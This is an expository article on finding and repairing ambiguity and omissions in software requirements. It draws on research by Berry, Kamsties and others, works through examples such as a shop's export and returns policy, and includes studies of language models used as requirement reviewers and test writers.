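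Kamsties and colleagues give an example of a requirement that pressing two buttons at once turns off the alarm. This could mean that the buttons silence an alarm that is sounding, or that they stop the device from raising alarms at all. Suppose the buttons only silence the current alarm, and a switch on the back disables alarms altogether. The sentence "The buttons turn off the alarm, and so does the switch on the back" would then mislead readers of a manual, who would expect both controls to do the same thing. This suggests that "turn off the alarm" has two meanings.

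Suppose the orders file has the oldest record first and the returns file has the newest first. "The orders file is sorted by creation date, and so is the returns file" is still true and doesn't mislead anyone about what "sorted" means. The sentence can cover both directions at once, as it should if "sorted by creation date" has one broad meaning.

### Look for borderline cases

If a phrase has only one meaning, the reviewer can check for cases where a reader cannot tell whether it applies. *Taming Ambiguity in Natural Language Requirements* (Kamsties and Paech, 2000) uses the example of a requirement to protect "a small group of human beings from the hostile elements of their environment". "Small group" is vague because it could mean 3, 10 or 50 people, and if 100 people are a small group, it is hard to argue that 101 are not. "Hostile elements" also covers many things, such as wind and rain,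 but the requirement's author could list them, so Kamsties and Paech call this phrase general.

Under one definition, a requirement has "genuine ambiguity" only if it has several discrete interpretations, no broader meaning covers them, and it needs clarification before it makes sense. For example, if a requirement says that a cash machine rejects the card if "it" is not valid, "it" could be the card or the customer's code. Vague and general requirements have a continuum of interpretations under one broad meaning. A requirement can belong to more than one of these three classes.

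Borderline cases do not rule out ambiguity, which is why this test comes last. The Stanford entry gives the example of a baseball bat that changes particle by particle into the animal. Halfway through, the object is a borderline case of both meanings of "bat", but the word still has two meanings.

The line between vagueness and generality is less firm. Kamsties and Paech call a requirement general even when it has borderline cases, as long as someone can make it precise. By that rule "a recent period" is general, because the manager can replace it with "the last 30 days". Berry and colleagues, who include Kamsties, would call it vague because it has borderline cases. The disagreement has little effect on the review, because under either label the manager needs to supply a limit if it matters.

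### Where the tests give unstable verdicts

The "and so does" test fails when one reading includes the other. If the speaker saw a male dog and Harold saw a female, "I saw a dog, and so did Harold" is true on the broad meaning of "dog". The mixed case therefore always seems available, and the test always indicates a single meaning. Berry's sentence about the lights has this problem because it has a third reading, which he calls more obscure, in which each light has one switch that it may share. A room with four switches and a room with one both fit this reading.

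Berry and colleagues repeat a requirement from the software engineer Alan Davis that shows the same difficulty. A system uses a small display format for up to 12 aircraft and a large format otherwise. "Up to 12" can include or exclude 12, and the inclusive reading covers every number that the exclusive one covers, so the "and so does" test won't separate them. A case with exactly 12 aircraft will, because the system should use the small format under the inclusive reading and the large format under the exclusive one.

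The tests may also fail for polysemy, where a word has several related meanings. According to *Ambiguity Tests, Polysemy, and Copredication*, an article in the Australasian Journal of Philosophy, critics often treat this failure as undeniable. Suppose a requirement says, "The clerk shall sign the invoice and e-mail it to the customer." The clerk may sign a sheet of paper and e-mail a file, yet "it" sounds natural, so the test suggests that "invoice" has one meaning. But if another requirement says to keep the invoice for ten years, the archivist can't tell whether to keep the paper or the file. Kamsties and colleagues consider polysemy a much larger problem in requirements documents than words with unrelated meanings, such as "bank". The test could therefore be least reliable for the double meanings that reviewers meet most often.

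A mixed case can sound wrong for other reasons. Zwicky and Sadock's "Stan croaked, and then Ollie croaked" is odd if Stan imitated a frog and Ollie died, but it becomes acceptable after a story in which Stan does animal impressions and Ollie has a weak heart and a terror of frogs. "My sister is the Ruritanian Secretary of State and a prominent composer" is about one person, so the sister cannot be the younger one in the first half and the older one in the second. A reviewer should therefore join statements about two different things, such as two files or two controls, rather than two facts about the same thing.

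Competent speakers also disagree about which meanings a sentence can have. Zwicky and Sadock thought that "John and Martha are married, and so are Dick and Pat" could mean that one pair are married to each other and the other pair to other people, but three linguists told them it could not. Zwicky and Sadock later objected to the use of intuitions in another author's ambiguity test. In reply, *Intuitions and Ambiguity Tests* (1987) rejected their criticisms but conceded that the original account of generality had been unclear.

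*Ambiguity, generality, and indeterminacy* (1990) separates tests for ambiguity from definitions of it, which helps when test results conflict. A test that detects no ambiguity doesn't prove that a sentence has one meaning. For requirements, testing the sentence against a concrete situation deserves the most weight, because it relies less on what sounds odd and shows where two finished products would differ.

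### Readings that depend on the project

All these tests work only if the reviewer has thought of the possible readings, and many readings occur only to people who know the project. Kamsties and colleagues count a requirement as ambiguous only if knowing the context doesn't settle its meaning. They don't consider whether the author left the requirement open on purpose, since an inspector usually cannot tell.

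Context can remove readings as well as add them. In 2000, Kamsties and Paech gave "Generate a dial tone" as an example of spurious ambiguity, since a newcomer may wonder which tone to generate but national standards define the frequency. A year later, Kamsties and colleagues pointed out that the same requirement is ambiguous in an international telephone system, because the national standards conflict.

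A requirement that looks clear on its own can also have a second reading when a reviewer compares it with another requirement. Kamsties and colleagues give the example of a nuclear power plant safety system that sends a signal when the pressure falls too low. One requirement introduces a button that an operator can press to block the signal, and another permits a "manual block" only while the pressure is below a set threshold. "Manual block" could mean pressing the button or the blocked state that follows. If the pressure later rises above the threshold, an existing block may continue on the first reading but must end on the second.

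Kamsties and colleagues report 54 context-dependent ambiguities from one document, against 4 in the language alone. Some of the 54 may not have been double meanings in the strict sense, because Kamsties and Paech also include vagueness and generality among context-dependent ambiguities, and the count isn't broken down by these classes.

### The pump rule: four readings or one missing detail

The tests are hard to apply to the water-tank requirement to shut off the pumps if the level "remains above 100 meters for more than 4 seconds". Kamsties and Paech explain that the tank is in a vessel exposed to wind and waves, so the level can change within the four seconds. The software engineers took "the level" to mean the minimum level, but it could also have meant the mean, median or root mean square.

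There is a good case that the sentence has four meanings. According to Kamsties and colleagues, engineers in many other fields would take the root mean square as the standard interpretation, so people with different training assign different meanings to the same words. There are only a few candidates, and the programmer has to choose one even if the sentence is read broadly, because the program has to calculate something. The choice also affects when the pumps stop.

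The sentence may be missing a detail. "Remains above" ordinarily means "does not fall below", which refers to the minimum, and the sentence doesn't mention a mean or a median. Anyone can also extend the list, for example by averaging over ten seconds or ignoring the highest and lowest values, so it looks more like a set of possible methods than a set of meanings. On this view, the author described the level but forgot to specify how to measure it when the surface moves.

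Applying the rule to one situation suggests that each side is partly right. In the earlier example, waves swing between 99 and 105 metres. One engineer can say that the level did not remain above 100, because it kept dropping to 99. Another can say that it did, using "level" as people do when they talk about the level of a lake on a windy day. "Water level" therefore has two readings, the height of the surface at an instant and its height with the waves evened out. The second reading lacks a detail, since the text doesn't specify how to even out the waves.

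The calculations support this division. If the waves are smooth and symmetrical, the mean and median are both 102 metres and the root mean square is 102.02, so the pumps would stop under all three readings but not under the minimum. For waves of this size, the mean and the root mean square lead to different decisions only if the mean is no more than about 2 centimetres below the limit. The median can differ more when the waves are uneven. If the surface stays at 99.5 metres for three seconds and at 103 for one, the mean is about 100.4 and the median is 99.5. Even so, the engineers' choice is dangerous because of the difference between an instantaneous level and a smoothed one.

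A reviewer who records four readings will show the list to an expert on the tank and ask which one is right. The list reminds the expert of the waves, but the expert may pick the best of the four without asking whether a fifth rule would be better. A reviewer who records a missing detail will ask how the system should calculate the level. That question allows any answer, including a different time window, but an expert who is thinking of calm water may say, "Read the sensor." A better first question is whether a brief dip below 100 metres should keep the pumps running. If the answer is no, the reviewer can ask for a formula and a time window.

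The decision is similar for a bank that waives its monthly charge if a customer "maintains a minimum balance in his or her checking account". Kamsties and Paech ask whether this means the average for the month or the balance on every day. Suppose the minimum is $1,000 and a customer's balance falls evenly from $3,000 on payday to $200. Her average is $1,600, so she avoids the charge on the first reading but not on the second. The daily reading is close to the plain words, and the average reading would need support from the bank's other rules or its practice.

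### Compare several people's interpretations

A reviewer who sees only one reading of a requirement can still find an ambiguity by asking other people. Kamsties and colleagues describe giving the requirements to several stakeholders, asking each for an interpretation and comparing the answers. They call this the most effective approach to inspection but consider it practical only for small sets of requirements. Researchers now do something similar with AI systems by sampling many solutions to one task and checking where they differ.

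The reviewer should ask a question whose answer differs between the readings, because people will usually say yes to "Is this clear?" For the shop's export, the reviewer could give each person the same list of orders and returns and ask how many records the file should contain. If one person answered 52 and another 352, this would reveal the two readings even if nobody had noticed them. Berry and colleagues suggest another version, in which a reader explains the requirement back to its author, who can easily spot a misinterpretation. They recommend these methods only where missing an ambiguity would cost at least as much as the extra work, and give part of the requirements for the International Space Station as an example.

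Davis proposed giving a sentence to ten people and calling it probably ambiguous if they interpret it in more than one way. Berry and colleagues would drop the "probably", but note that an eleventh person may find a reading the first ten missed. If one reader in ten would choose a second reading, and the readers answer independently, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.9¹⁰, about 35%. With three readers it is 73%.

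Different answers to a requirement do not show what kind of defect it has. Berry and colleagues cite Gause and Weinberg's example of a requirement to protect a small group of people, which could lead to an igloo, a Bavarian castle or a space station. The designs differ because the text leaves out the cost, size, material and environment. Calling every disagreement an ambiguity therefore repeats the problem with the Massey classification, which counts missing information as ambiguity. Comparing answers is better for finding a doubtful phrase than for classifying the defect. The reviewer can then use the paraphrases and the concrete situation to decide what is wrong with the phrase.

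Comparing readers' interpretations also helps to separate harmful ambiguities from harmless ones. In a 2006 paper on ambiguity in requirements, Francis Chantree and colleagues called an ambiguity innocuous if all its readers interpret it the same way and nocuous if they interpret it differently. Berry's example "All persons have a unique national insurance number" has the same structure as the sentence about the lights. It could mean that everybody shares one number, but no reader would take it that way. Rewriting such sentences would take time away from fixing the harmful ones. Chantree and colleagues also let a team decide how much agreement it needs before it treats an ambiguity as harmless, which makes sense because a misreading does more harm in a reactor than in a newsletter.

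Many ambiguities turn out to be harmless. In experiments by Kamsties and colleagues, German students who translated requirements into a formal notation interpreted 72% of the ambiguities correctly. The researchers concluded that inspectors don't need to find them all. But the students did not interpret the other 28% correctly, and the figure doesn't show how serious those ambiguities were. Inspectors also missed most of the ambiguities. Teams of three who spent a total of 4.5 hours found 18% with a general checklist and reading procedure, and 25% with a version designed for the type of system.

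Agreement is weak evidence when the readers share an assumption. Ten software engineers might all read the pump rule as a minimum, and a reviewer comparing their answers would call it harmless. It helps to choose readers with different backgrounds, such as a mechanical engineer or someone who has worked on the vessel, and to give them recorded water levels and ask when the pumps should stop. The recording helps only if it includes waves, so somebody still has to think of rough water before the comparison can reveal the problem.

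## Finding the cases a specification leaves out

The tests for double meanings and borderline cases apply to a phrase, so a reviewer cannot use them to find an omitted case such as the shop manager's empty export. K C, Ghandiparsi and colleagues (2025) allowed for this difference in *Demystifying Feature Requests*, where they had two people label defects in users' requests for new software features. The annotators highlighted the doubtful words for each ambiguity, but described missing information without highlighting any text. To notice what is missing, a reviewer needs an outside list of what the system may have to deal with.

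### A table of conditions

A decision table lists every combination of the conditions that affect a decision and gives the outcome for each. Suppose the shop's software also handles returns, and the manager has written three requirements:

> The system shall refund the price if a customer returns an item within 30 days with a receipt.
>
> The system shall give store credit if a customer returns an undamaged item within 30 days without a receipt.
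>
> The system shall refuse a damaged item after 30 days.

The decision depends on three yes-or-no conditions, which have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations:

| Row | Within 30 days? | Receipt? | Damaged? | Outcome in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Refund |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refund |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Store credit |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | **No rule** |
| 5 | No | Yes | No | **No rule** |
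| 6 | No | Yes | Yes | Refuse |
| 7 | No | No | No | **No rule** |
| 8 | No | No | Yes | Refuse |

Each requirement is clear on its own and no two conflict, yet three of the eight rows have no outcome. Rows 5 and 7 are the late return of an undamaged item, which probably happens every week. One programmer might assume that the shop refuses all late returns. Another might infer from the third requirement, which mentions only damaged items, that the shop accepts undamaged ones. Row 2 has an outcome, but it may be unintended. The manager may have wanted to refund customers whose goods arrived broken, or she may not have thought about damage when she wrote the first rule.

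A computer can find the empty rows by logic. If W stands for "within 30 days", R for "receipt" and D for "damaged", the three requirements cover

(W ∧ R) ∨ (W ∧ ¬R ∧ ¬D) ∨ (¬W ∧ D)

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The requirements are complete for these conditions if the formula is true for every combination. It is false for (W ∧ ¬R ∧ D) ∨ (¬W ∧ ¬D), which is row 4 together with rows 5 and 7. Automatic checking becomes more useful as the conditions multiply, since ten of them have 1,024 combinations. Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw, in *Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications*, describe a technique from the US Naval Research Laboratory that detects missing cases in requirements written as tables. It also detects circular definitions and cases with more than one possible outcome.

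### A model of the system's states

A table of conditions suits a decision that depends only on present facts. Many systems also respond to what happened earlier, as in the requirement "The system shall lock an account after five failed logins." A state model for this requirement has two states, open and locked, and lists the events that can occur in each. The requirement covers only the fifth wrong password on an open account. It does not specify whether a correct password after four wrong ones resets the count. If the count does not reset, a customer who mistypes her password once a month will lose access in the fifth month. The requirement also does not cover a correct password on a locked account, or what happens to the lock if nobody tries to log in for a day.

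Jaffe and Leveson (1989), in *Completeness, robustness, and safety in real-time software requirements specification*, took up this problem for systems that have to react to events in time, and in 1991 they and two colleagues published a set of criteria for checking such requirements. The central idea is response completeness: in every state, the specification must define a response to every possible input, and also to receiving no input for a given time. Suppose several transitions leave a state on the same input, with conditions c₁, c₂, … cₙ. The specification is complete at that point if

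c₁ ∨ c₂ ∨ … ∨ cₙ is always true

and it is consistent if no two of the conditions can be true at once. If an account stays open after fewer than five wrong passwords and locks after more than five, the first test fails because nothing happens at exactly five.

Heimdahl and Leveson (1996), in *Completeness and consistency in hierarchical state-based requirements*, automated part of this check. They analysed the conditions in the requirements model directly, because a large system can reach too many combinations of states to generate and examine each one. They tried the method on the requirements for TCAS II, which warns airline pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them how to avoid a collision. The analysis found some situations with no defined response and others with conflicting responses.

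Such tools also produce false alarms. A checker that treats every comparison as a separate yes-or-no fact may report a gap for the case where x − y is more than 1,200 and x is less than y + 1,200, which is impossible for any pair of numbers. If false alarms greatly outnumber real errors, engineers can easily overlook the real ones. *Completeness and Consistency of Tabular Requirements* describes checking if-then tables in Simulink, a widely used engineering tool, with a solver that can reason about arithmetic and should therefore rule out such impossible cases.

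A response-complete specification can allow a range of values for an output, and every program that stays within the range is then correct. A specification can also be response-complete when its responses are bad, since "do nothing" counts as a response.

### Domain models, paired operations and stories of use

A domain model lists the things a system deals with and how they are related. In the shop, one order can contain several items, a customer can return only some of them, and the person who returns a gift is not the person who paid for it. Comparing the returns policy with these facts raises new questions, such as how much the shop should refund a customer who buys three items for the price of two and returns one. The table's eight rows do not include this case because nobody made the discount a condition.

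Some requirements normally need a partner, and a checklist of paired operations can show when one is missing. A system that locks accounts needs a way to unlock them, and one that accepts an email address needs to check it. *A Domain-Specific approach to Verification & Validation of Software Requirements* (Chughtai, 2012) turned such pairs into rules and applied them to requirements from five commercial systems. One rule was that every data input must have at least one requirement to validate it. Across the five systems, this rule produced 66 warnings, of which 23 were real defects and 43 false alarms. In one system, all 23 of its warnings were false alarms. Another rule, that every use case must include a validation requirement, produced 48 warnings, and Chughtai counted them all as real. That is reasonable only if every use case in these systems needs validation, so the perfect score may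 reflect the standard used to judge the warnings more than the quality of the rule.

Stories of use follow a person through a task, including the points where something goes wrong. For example, a customer brings back a lamp after three weeks with her receipt, and under the table of conditions she is due a refund. But the bank has since replaced the card she paid with, and the requirements do not cover where the money should go. Stories help reviewers find such problems, which a table includes only if somebody has already thought of them. However, reviewers cannot tell whether they have told enough stories, whereas with a table they can at least see when every row has an outcome.

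### Complete with respect to what?

Filling in rows 4, 5 and 7 would make the returns policy complete for three conditions. Adding a fourth, such as whether the customer bought the item in a sale, would double the table to 16 rows and might reveal more gaps. Didar Zowghi and Vincenzo Gervasi, who studied how requirements change during a project, call a set of requirements complete with respect to the customer's goals if it is enough, together with what is known about the domain, to achieve them. A reviewer who leaves out a goal or part of the domain can therefore call a specification complete when it is not.

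The same limit applies to the state-based checks. A tool can report that a specification defines no response to an input in the model, but it cannot report an input that nobody put there. For example, a model of the vessel's pumps with two inputs, "level above 100 metres" and "level not above 100 metres", could pass every check without including waves. Reviewers should therefore record what they compared the text with. Somebody else can check and extend the claim that every combination of date, receipt and damage has an outcome, but not the claim that the requirements are complete.

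Zowghi and Gervasi also argue that making requirements more complete can make them less consistent. If the manager fills row 5 by adding "The system shall give store credit for any late return", the new rule also covers row 7, but it creates conflicting outcomes in rows 6 and 8. The table needs rechecking after each addition.

### Omissions that follow from the scope

Some omissions are easier to foresee than others. An article by Berry and four colleagues, included in the course notes *SE463 Software Requirements* (Berry, 2025), divides requirements into two categories. *Scope-determining* requirements decide what the system is for, and *scope-determined* requirements follow from that decision. In a pocket calculator that adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides, the four operations set the scope. The response to division by zero is scope-determined, because anybody who includes division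 will eventually have to handle a zero divisor, whether or not the specification mentions it. Adding a square-root key would change the scope.

Berry and colleagues use the distinction to explain a long dispute about whether to write all requirements before coding begins. Opponents say that new requirements never stop coming and that users often discover what they want only after trying a version of the system. This is true mainly of scope-determining requirements. Supporters say that finding a missing requirement later is expensive. This matters most for scope-determined requirements, which an engineer could have found by thinking through the chosen scope. The shop's empty export is scope-determined, so a reviewer can find it from the sentence and some knowledge of exports. If the manager realises after a month that she also wants gift cards in the file, a reviewer could not have found that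 requirement by building a table or state model of the original one.

The work needed to handle a case discovered late depends partly on the program's structure. Another of Berry's examples is a program that merges two sorted files into one. If it later has to handle an unsorted file, the programmer may have to restructure the code, because the program must keep much more of its input for later comparisons.

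Berry and colleagues looked at 134 defect tickets from 16 projects in one company to see which kind of omission causes more trouble. Eight projects had written their requirements in advance, and eight had used agile methods, in which a team specifies and codes a few requirements at a time. All the tickets were from after delivery and came from missing requirements, since an earlier study had removed the few that were coding errors. Missing scope-determined requirements accounted for 96.3% of the tickets, with almost no difference between the two groups of projects. By this count, the teams could in principle have foreseen nearly all the omissions that led to tickets.

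That conclusion depends heavily on one person's judgement. Anzira Rahman, a co-author who had worked at the company, classified the tickets about ten years after she had last seen them. She had answered only 8 of 14 practice questions correctly before Berry discussed her mistakes with her. Three other authors, who did not know the business, agreed poorly when they classified the same tickets. Defect tickets may also under-represent scope-determining requirements, because users may request new features through other channels. The study is better evidence that foreseeable omissions are common than that they make up 96% of all omissions.

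### Inspections in which each reviewer has one job

Foreseeable omissions go unnoticed if nobody looks for them. *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections* (Porter, Votta and Basili, 1995) tested whether reviewers find more faults when each has a specific task. The reviewers were 48 graduate students. Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers from Lucent Technologies in a follow-up paper with nearly the same title.

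In both experiments, teams of three inspected two specifications, one for a system that monitors water levels in a steam generator and one for a car's cruise control. The researchers knew of 42 faults in the first and 26 in the second, and had planted none of them. Each reviewer read alone for up to two hours, and the team then met for up to two hours to collect its findings. A team used one of three methods:

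- In the *ad hoc* method, reviewers received only a list of fault classes, divided into omission and commission.
- In the *checklist* method, they also received general questions, such as whether the author had considered undesired events and specified a response to each.
- In the *scenario* method, each reviewer followed a different procedure for finding one group of faults. A "scenario" here is a set of instructions for the reviewer, not a story about a user.

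Teams that began with scenarios used them again for the second document, because having used scenarios might have changed how they used the other methods. One scenario covered inconsistent data types, another incorrect functions, and the third missing or ambiguous functions. The third was a manual check of response completeness, in which the reviewer lists the events that each requirement monitors, then looks for a sequence of events that gives no output and one that could give several.

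The table gives the average share of known faults that a team found.

| Method | Students, water level | Students, cruise control | Professionals, water level | Professionals, cruise control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | 43% | 31% | 24% | 27% |
| Checklist | 41% | 24% | 17% | 15% |
| Scenario | 57% | 45% | 43% | 33% |

Scenarios raised detection from 35% to 51% among students and from 21% to 38% among professionals. Reviewers with checklists did no better than reviewers given only the fault classes. Each average in the professional columns comes from only two inspections, so those figures are rough, but scenarios came first for both groups and both documents. The gain is surprising because Porter and Votta estimated that the scenarios, which give reviewers a procedure for finding faults, addressed only about half of the faults covered by the checklist's questions.

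Student reviewers who used scenarios found more of the faults their scenario targeted than other student reviewers did, and no fewer of the other faults. This suggests that looking for missing functions doesn't make a reviewer miss other problems. Porter and Votta do not break down the professionals' results in this way. Because one scenario covered both missing and ambiguous functions, the experiments cannot show whether assigning a reviewer to omissions alone would work as well. The "ambiguity" in that scenario was mostly a sequence of events with several possible outputs, which can happen even if every sentence has one meaning.

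Team meetings did not make up for what individuals missed. In meetings, the professionals found a further 5.0% of the known faults but failed to record 6.7% that a member had already found alone. For the students, these figures were 3.9% and 7.2%.

Later replications disagree about whether scenarios help. Chughtai's survey includes one by Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio in 1997 and one by Sandahl and colleagues in 1998, neither of which found an improvement. Chughtai suggests several reasons for the first result: the reviewers were undergraduates, most had little or no professional experience, they were not native speakers of English, and cruise control was unfamiliar in Europe. A reviewer who has never used cruise control would find it hard to follow a procedure for working out what it should do after an unusual sequence of events. The original specifications also suited the method because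 most of their text was in a tabular notation that lists events and modes explicitly, whereas a reviewer of ordinary prose would have to build that list first.

### Language models as reviewers

A language model is trained on text about many systems, so it could supply some of the outside knowledge that a reviewer lacks. K C and colleagues tested GPT-4o on feature requests for Mastodon, a social network, and Signal, a messaging app. Their two annotators had found 57 of 100 requests incomplete. The annotators' agreement varied, with kappas of 0.65, 0.40 and 0.87 in three successive batches. The researchers gave GPT-4o a definition of incompleteness and asked it either to list the missing information or to report no defect.

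Without examples, the model flagged every incomplete request, a recall of 1.0. Its precision, the share of flagged requests that were really incomplete, was 0.571. The test set had about 70 requests, of which 40 were incomplete, so flagging every request would give the same precision. The model must therefore have flagged essentially all of them. Adding six labelled examples raised precision only to 0.588. The model's lists of missing information also had little in common with the annotators' lists. Their average similarity was at most 0.27 in every setting, on a measure where identical texts score 1. A reviewer can nearly always think of another detail to ask for, so the hard part is judging which omissions matter.

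Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, measured whether a model's tests catch bugs caused by cases missing from a ticket, a short written request for code. They wrote 26 small Python tasks. In 18 of them the ticket leaves out edge cases, and the other 8 are well-specified algorithm problems for comparison. Each task has a fuller list of rules and a separate set of tests that no model sees. One model writes a function from the ticket, and another, Claude Sonnet 4.6, writes tests for that function.

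The main experiment used 8 of the 18 tasks, with 48 drafts by two models. Of these drafts, 30 had bugs. The tests caught very different numbers depending on what the test writer had to work with:

| Material and instructions for the test writer | Buggy drafts caught, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Ticket only | 0 |
| Ticket only, twice as many tests | 3 |
| Ticket, with an instruction to break the task into behaviours first | 2 |
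| Ticket, with an instruction to test edge cases and invalid input | 18 |
| Ticket, with many random inputs and general properties to check | 28 |
| Ticket and the full rules as a paragraph | 27 |
| Ticket and the full rules as a list, with one test for each | 30 |

Telling the model to look for edge cases helped a lot, but mainly with the obvious ones. The tests caught all six drafts of a page-numbering function that mishandled page numbers below 1. They caught only two of six drafts of a function that forces a number into a range. Those drafts failed when the range's lower limit was above its upper limit.

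A second difficulty is that tests can reject correct code. On three trickier tasks, tests written from the ticket with the edge-case instruction did so in 33% of checks, compared with 0% for tests written from the rules. One task was to convert a positive integer into an Excel column name. In all three attempts, the model tested 0 and assumed that the function should raise an error, but the reference solution returns an empty string. The random-input method did well on detection, but 2 of its 15 sets of tests rejected the reference solution because they required an error for the Roman numeral "IIII", which no rule forbade. In both examples, the model found a relevant case but made up the expected result. It would be safer to have the model report such cases as questions for the ticket's author.

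False alarms were more common when Haeri and Ghelichi used existing software as the standard. For functions from Python's standard library, tests written without the rules rejected correct code 68% of the time, because the model's guesses about unstated behaviour differed from what the library does.

The perfect score of 30 is partly a product of the design, because the same two people wrote most of the tickets and rules, and the rules name the cases that the tickets leave out. To address this, the researchers added six tasks whose edge cases come from published standards, such as the checksum in book numbers. On those tasks, tests written from the rules caught every bug, while tests written from the tickets with the edge-case instruction caught 32%. Asking a model to derive the rules from the ticket recovered only part of the benefit, because it mostly restated the behaviour that the ticket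 already described. Removing the validation rules from the full specification cut the number of buggy drafts caught from 30 to 6. The remaining tests were all correct but no longer covered the cases that the missing rules had described.

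## Repairing a requirement by choosing a reading or adding content

The models that wrote tests from a ticket often found a relevant case and then invented the expected result. People who repair requirements can make the same mistake, because a reworded sentence looks finished no matter who supplied the answer. A repair therefore starts with a question to somebody who can answer it. The shop manager's requirement needs a reading chosen at one point and content added at others:

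> Export open orders and returns from a recent period, sorted by creation date.

### Choose a reading and remove the others

The programmer writes out the two readings, one that gives 52 records and one that gives 352. The manager ordered the export, so she has the authority to decide. The programmer asks her, "Do you want closed returns in the file?" and she says no. The new wording repeats the adjective, which removes the other reading:

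> Export open orders and open returns from a recent period, sorted by creation date.

The programmer records the choice: "Closed returns excluded. Shop manager, 3 March." Without this note, a later programmer who notices 300 missing returns may think they were left out by mistake and put them back. The export now also depends on when a return counts as open, which the requirement doesn't define. The manager explains that a return is open until the shop has paid the refund, and the programmer adds this to the document's list of terms.

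Tjong (2008), in *Avoiding Ambiguity in Requirements Specifications*, found the same pattern in the phrase "applicable regulatory and utility technical requirements", where "applicable" may describe only the regulatory requirements or both kinds. Her thesis derives rules for clearer wording from nine industrial specifications, but she concludes that the ultimate way to settle an ambiguity is to ask the author. Her tool only flags suspicious words, so a person has to judge whether each one is ambiguous and, if so, rewrite the sentence.

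An author can also remove a reading without rewording the sentence. Berry and colleagues discuss a system that must raise an alert about any plane that "is non-friendly and has an unknown mission or the potential" to reach restricted airspace in the next five minutes. If N stands for "non-friendly", U for "unknown mission" and P for the potential to reach the airspace, the two readings are:

N ∧ (U ∨ P)

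(N ∧ U) ∨ P

The two readings differ only for a friendly aircraft that could soon enter the airspace, which sets off the alert only on the second reading. In the handbook, the first reading is the intended one. One of the handbook's repairs puts brackets around the last two conditions. Another is a convention that "and" always binds more tightly than "or", but then the writer has to repeat "non-friendly" to keep the intended meaning, and everybody has to know the convention.

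They also suggest adding test cases. A test case rules out a reading only if the readings disagree about the result. In one of their examples, a friendly aircraft causes no alarm, which rules out the second reading. In the other, a non-friendly aircraft enters the airspace within five minutes and causes an alarm. Both readings give that result, so this example doesn't help.

### Set a limit or name who sets it

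"Recent" has one meaning, so the manager has no readings to choose between. The programmer asks how old an order can be before she no longer needs it in the file. She says about a month, and they agree on 30 days:

> Export open orders and open returns created in the last 30 days, sorted by creation date.

A tester can now check the export with one order that is 29 days old and another that is 31 days old. The boundary also needs to be explicit, so the programmer notes that the day of the export counts as the first of the 30 days. Berry and colleagues make a similar repair to a requirement about the small display for "up to 12" aircraft, which they change to "up to and including 12".

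The programmer should also test the 30-day limit on a case that matters to the manager, such as an open order from 45 days ago. The limit removes that order from the file, although its customer has waited longest. If the manager tracks late orders in another report, she can keep the limit. Otherwise she may want it to apply only to returns.

When no single number is right, the requirement can specify who decides, for example "created in a period that the user enters". This also works for qualities that are hard to measure. A tester cannot check "The layout shall be acceptable" but can check "The head of the warehouse shall approve the layout", even though her standard may be hard to predict.

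### Say when a choice is free

"Sorted by creation date" covers both directions, so the programmer asks whether either would do. The manager says yes, because she always re-sorts the file in a spreadsheet. The requirement was not defective on this point, but a few extra words will stop a tester from raising the question again:

> Export open orders and open returns created in the last 30 days, sorted by creation date in either direction.

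The programmer should ask whether the choice matters before proposing an answer. A manager who sees "oldest first" in a draft may approve it because it sounds sensible, and the requirement would then include a restriction that nobody needed.

### Add what is missing

The requirement still lacks a file format and a rule for a period with no open orders or returns. The manager doesn't know what to put for either, because she sends the file to the shop's accountant, whose bookkeeping program reads it. The accountant knows that the program needs a CSV file, which is plain text with commas between the values. She also knows that it stops with an error if the file is completely empty, but accepts one with only column headings. The programmer takes these answers to the manager, who approves them:

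> Export open orders and open returns created in the last 30 days to a CSV file, sorted by creation date in either direction. If there are none, write a file that contains only the column headings.

The programmer then compares the new text with the other requirements. If one of them has the system delete exports without records every night, the accountant may never receive the file of headings.

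A repair can easily introduce a conflict. To clarify the aircraft requirement, Berry and colleagues add a comment that a non-friendly aircraft is acceptable if it has a known mission or is more than five minutes away. Under this comment, a non-friendly aircraft with a known mission is acceptable even when it is three minutes away, but the intended reading of the requirement calls for an alert. The comment should use "and" instead of "or".

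Sometimes nobody who knows the answer is available. Berry and colleagues note that the engineers who write a specification often move to other projects before the programmers have questions. Tjong examined a requirement to delete fuel bundles from a database "after a cask load has been approved", which doesn't specify who approves the load or deletes the bundles. She could not ask its author, so she inferred from the rest of the document that the engineer does both, and rewrote the requirement to include this. Her inference is reasonable, but a team should record it as an assumption, because readers can't tell from the new sentence that the author never confirmed it.

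Tjong's repair of another requirement, "All data should be validated after entry and any errors should be advised", is less successful. She points out that it doesn't identify who validates the data or who should be told about the errors. Guessing from the context, she makes the manager responsible for validating the data and reporting errors, but her new sentence still doesn't identify who receives the reports. A reviewer can catch this kind of omission by checking the new text against the original list of questions.

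### What a wrong diagnosis costs

A reviewer who mistakes an omission for an ambiguity will ask the author to choose from a list that may not contain the right answer. For the empty export, the reviewer might ask the manager, "Did you mean an empty file or a message on the screen?" She picks the empty file because it seems more natural, and the accountant's program stops. She had not thought about the case, but the question implies that she had, so she has no reason to consult the accountant. Asking an author to choose between Gause and Weinberg's igloo, castle and space station would cause the same problem.

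The opposite mistake adds text without removing the double meaning. A reviewer might see that two programmers have treated returns differently, decide that the manager forgot to describe them, and add a sentence:

> Export open orders and returns from a recent period, sorted by creation date. The file shall show the status of each return.

Both readings are still possible. One programmer will export 352 records with a status for each return, and the other will export 52, with the status "open" for all 12 returns. The new sentence may even mislead the second programmer, since a status column is useful only if the statuses differ. The reviewer has recorded the defect as repaired, so the next person is less likely to look at it.

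Translation into a formal notation can settle an ambiguity without anyone noticing that there was one. An engineer who sees only one meaning in the original sentence might specify that the file contains a record x if

recent(x) ∧ ((order(x) ∧ open(x)) ∨ return(x))

This formula has a single meaning, but it includes the 300 closed returns. A completeness check will not find the mistake, because the formula gives an answer for every record once someone defines "recent".

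Berry and colleagues nevertheless list formalisation among the ways to detect ambiguity, hoping that precise notation will expose the problem. It does if the engineer stops to ask what the word "open" applies to. A team can improve its chances by having two engineers translate the sentence separately, or by turning the formula back into ordinary words for the manager. She can't check the formula, but she will object if she reads "The file will include closed returns."

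### Openness that somebody wants

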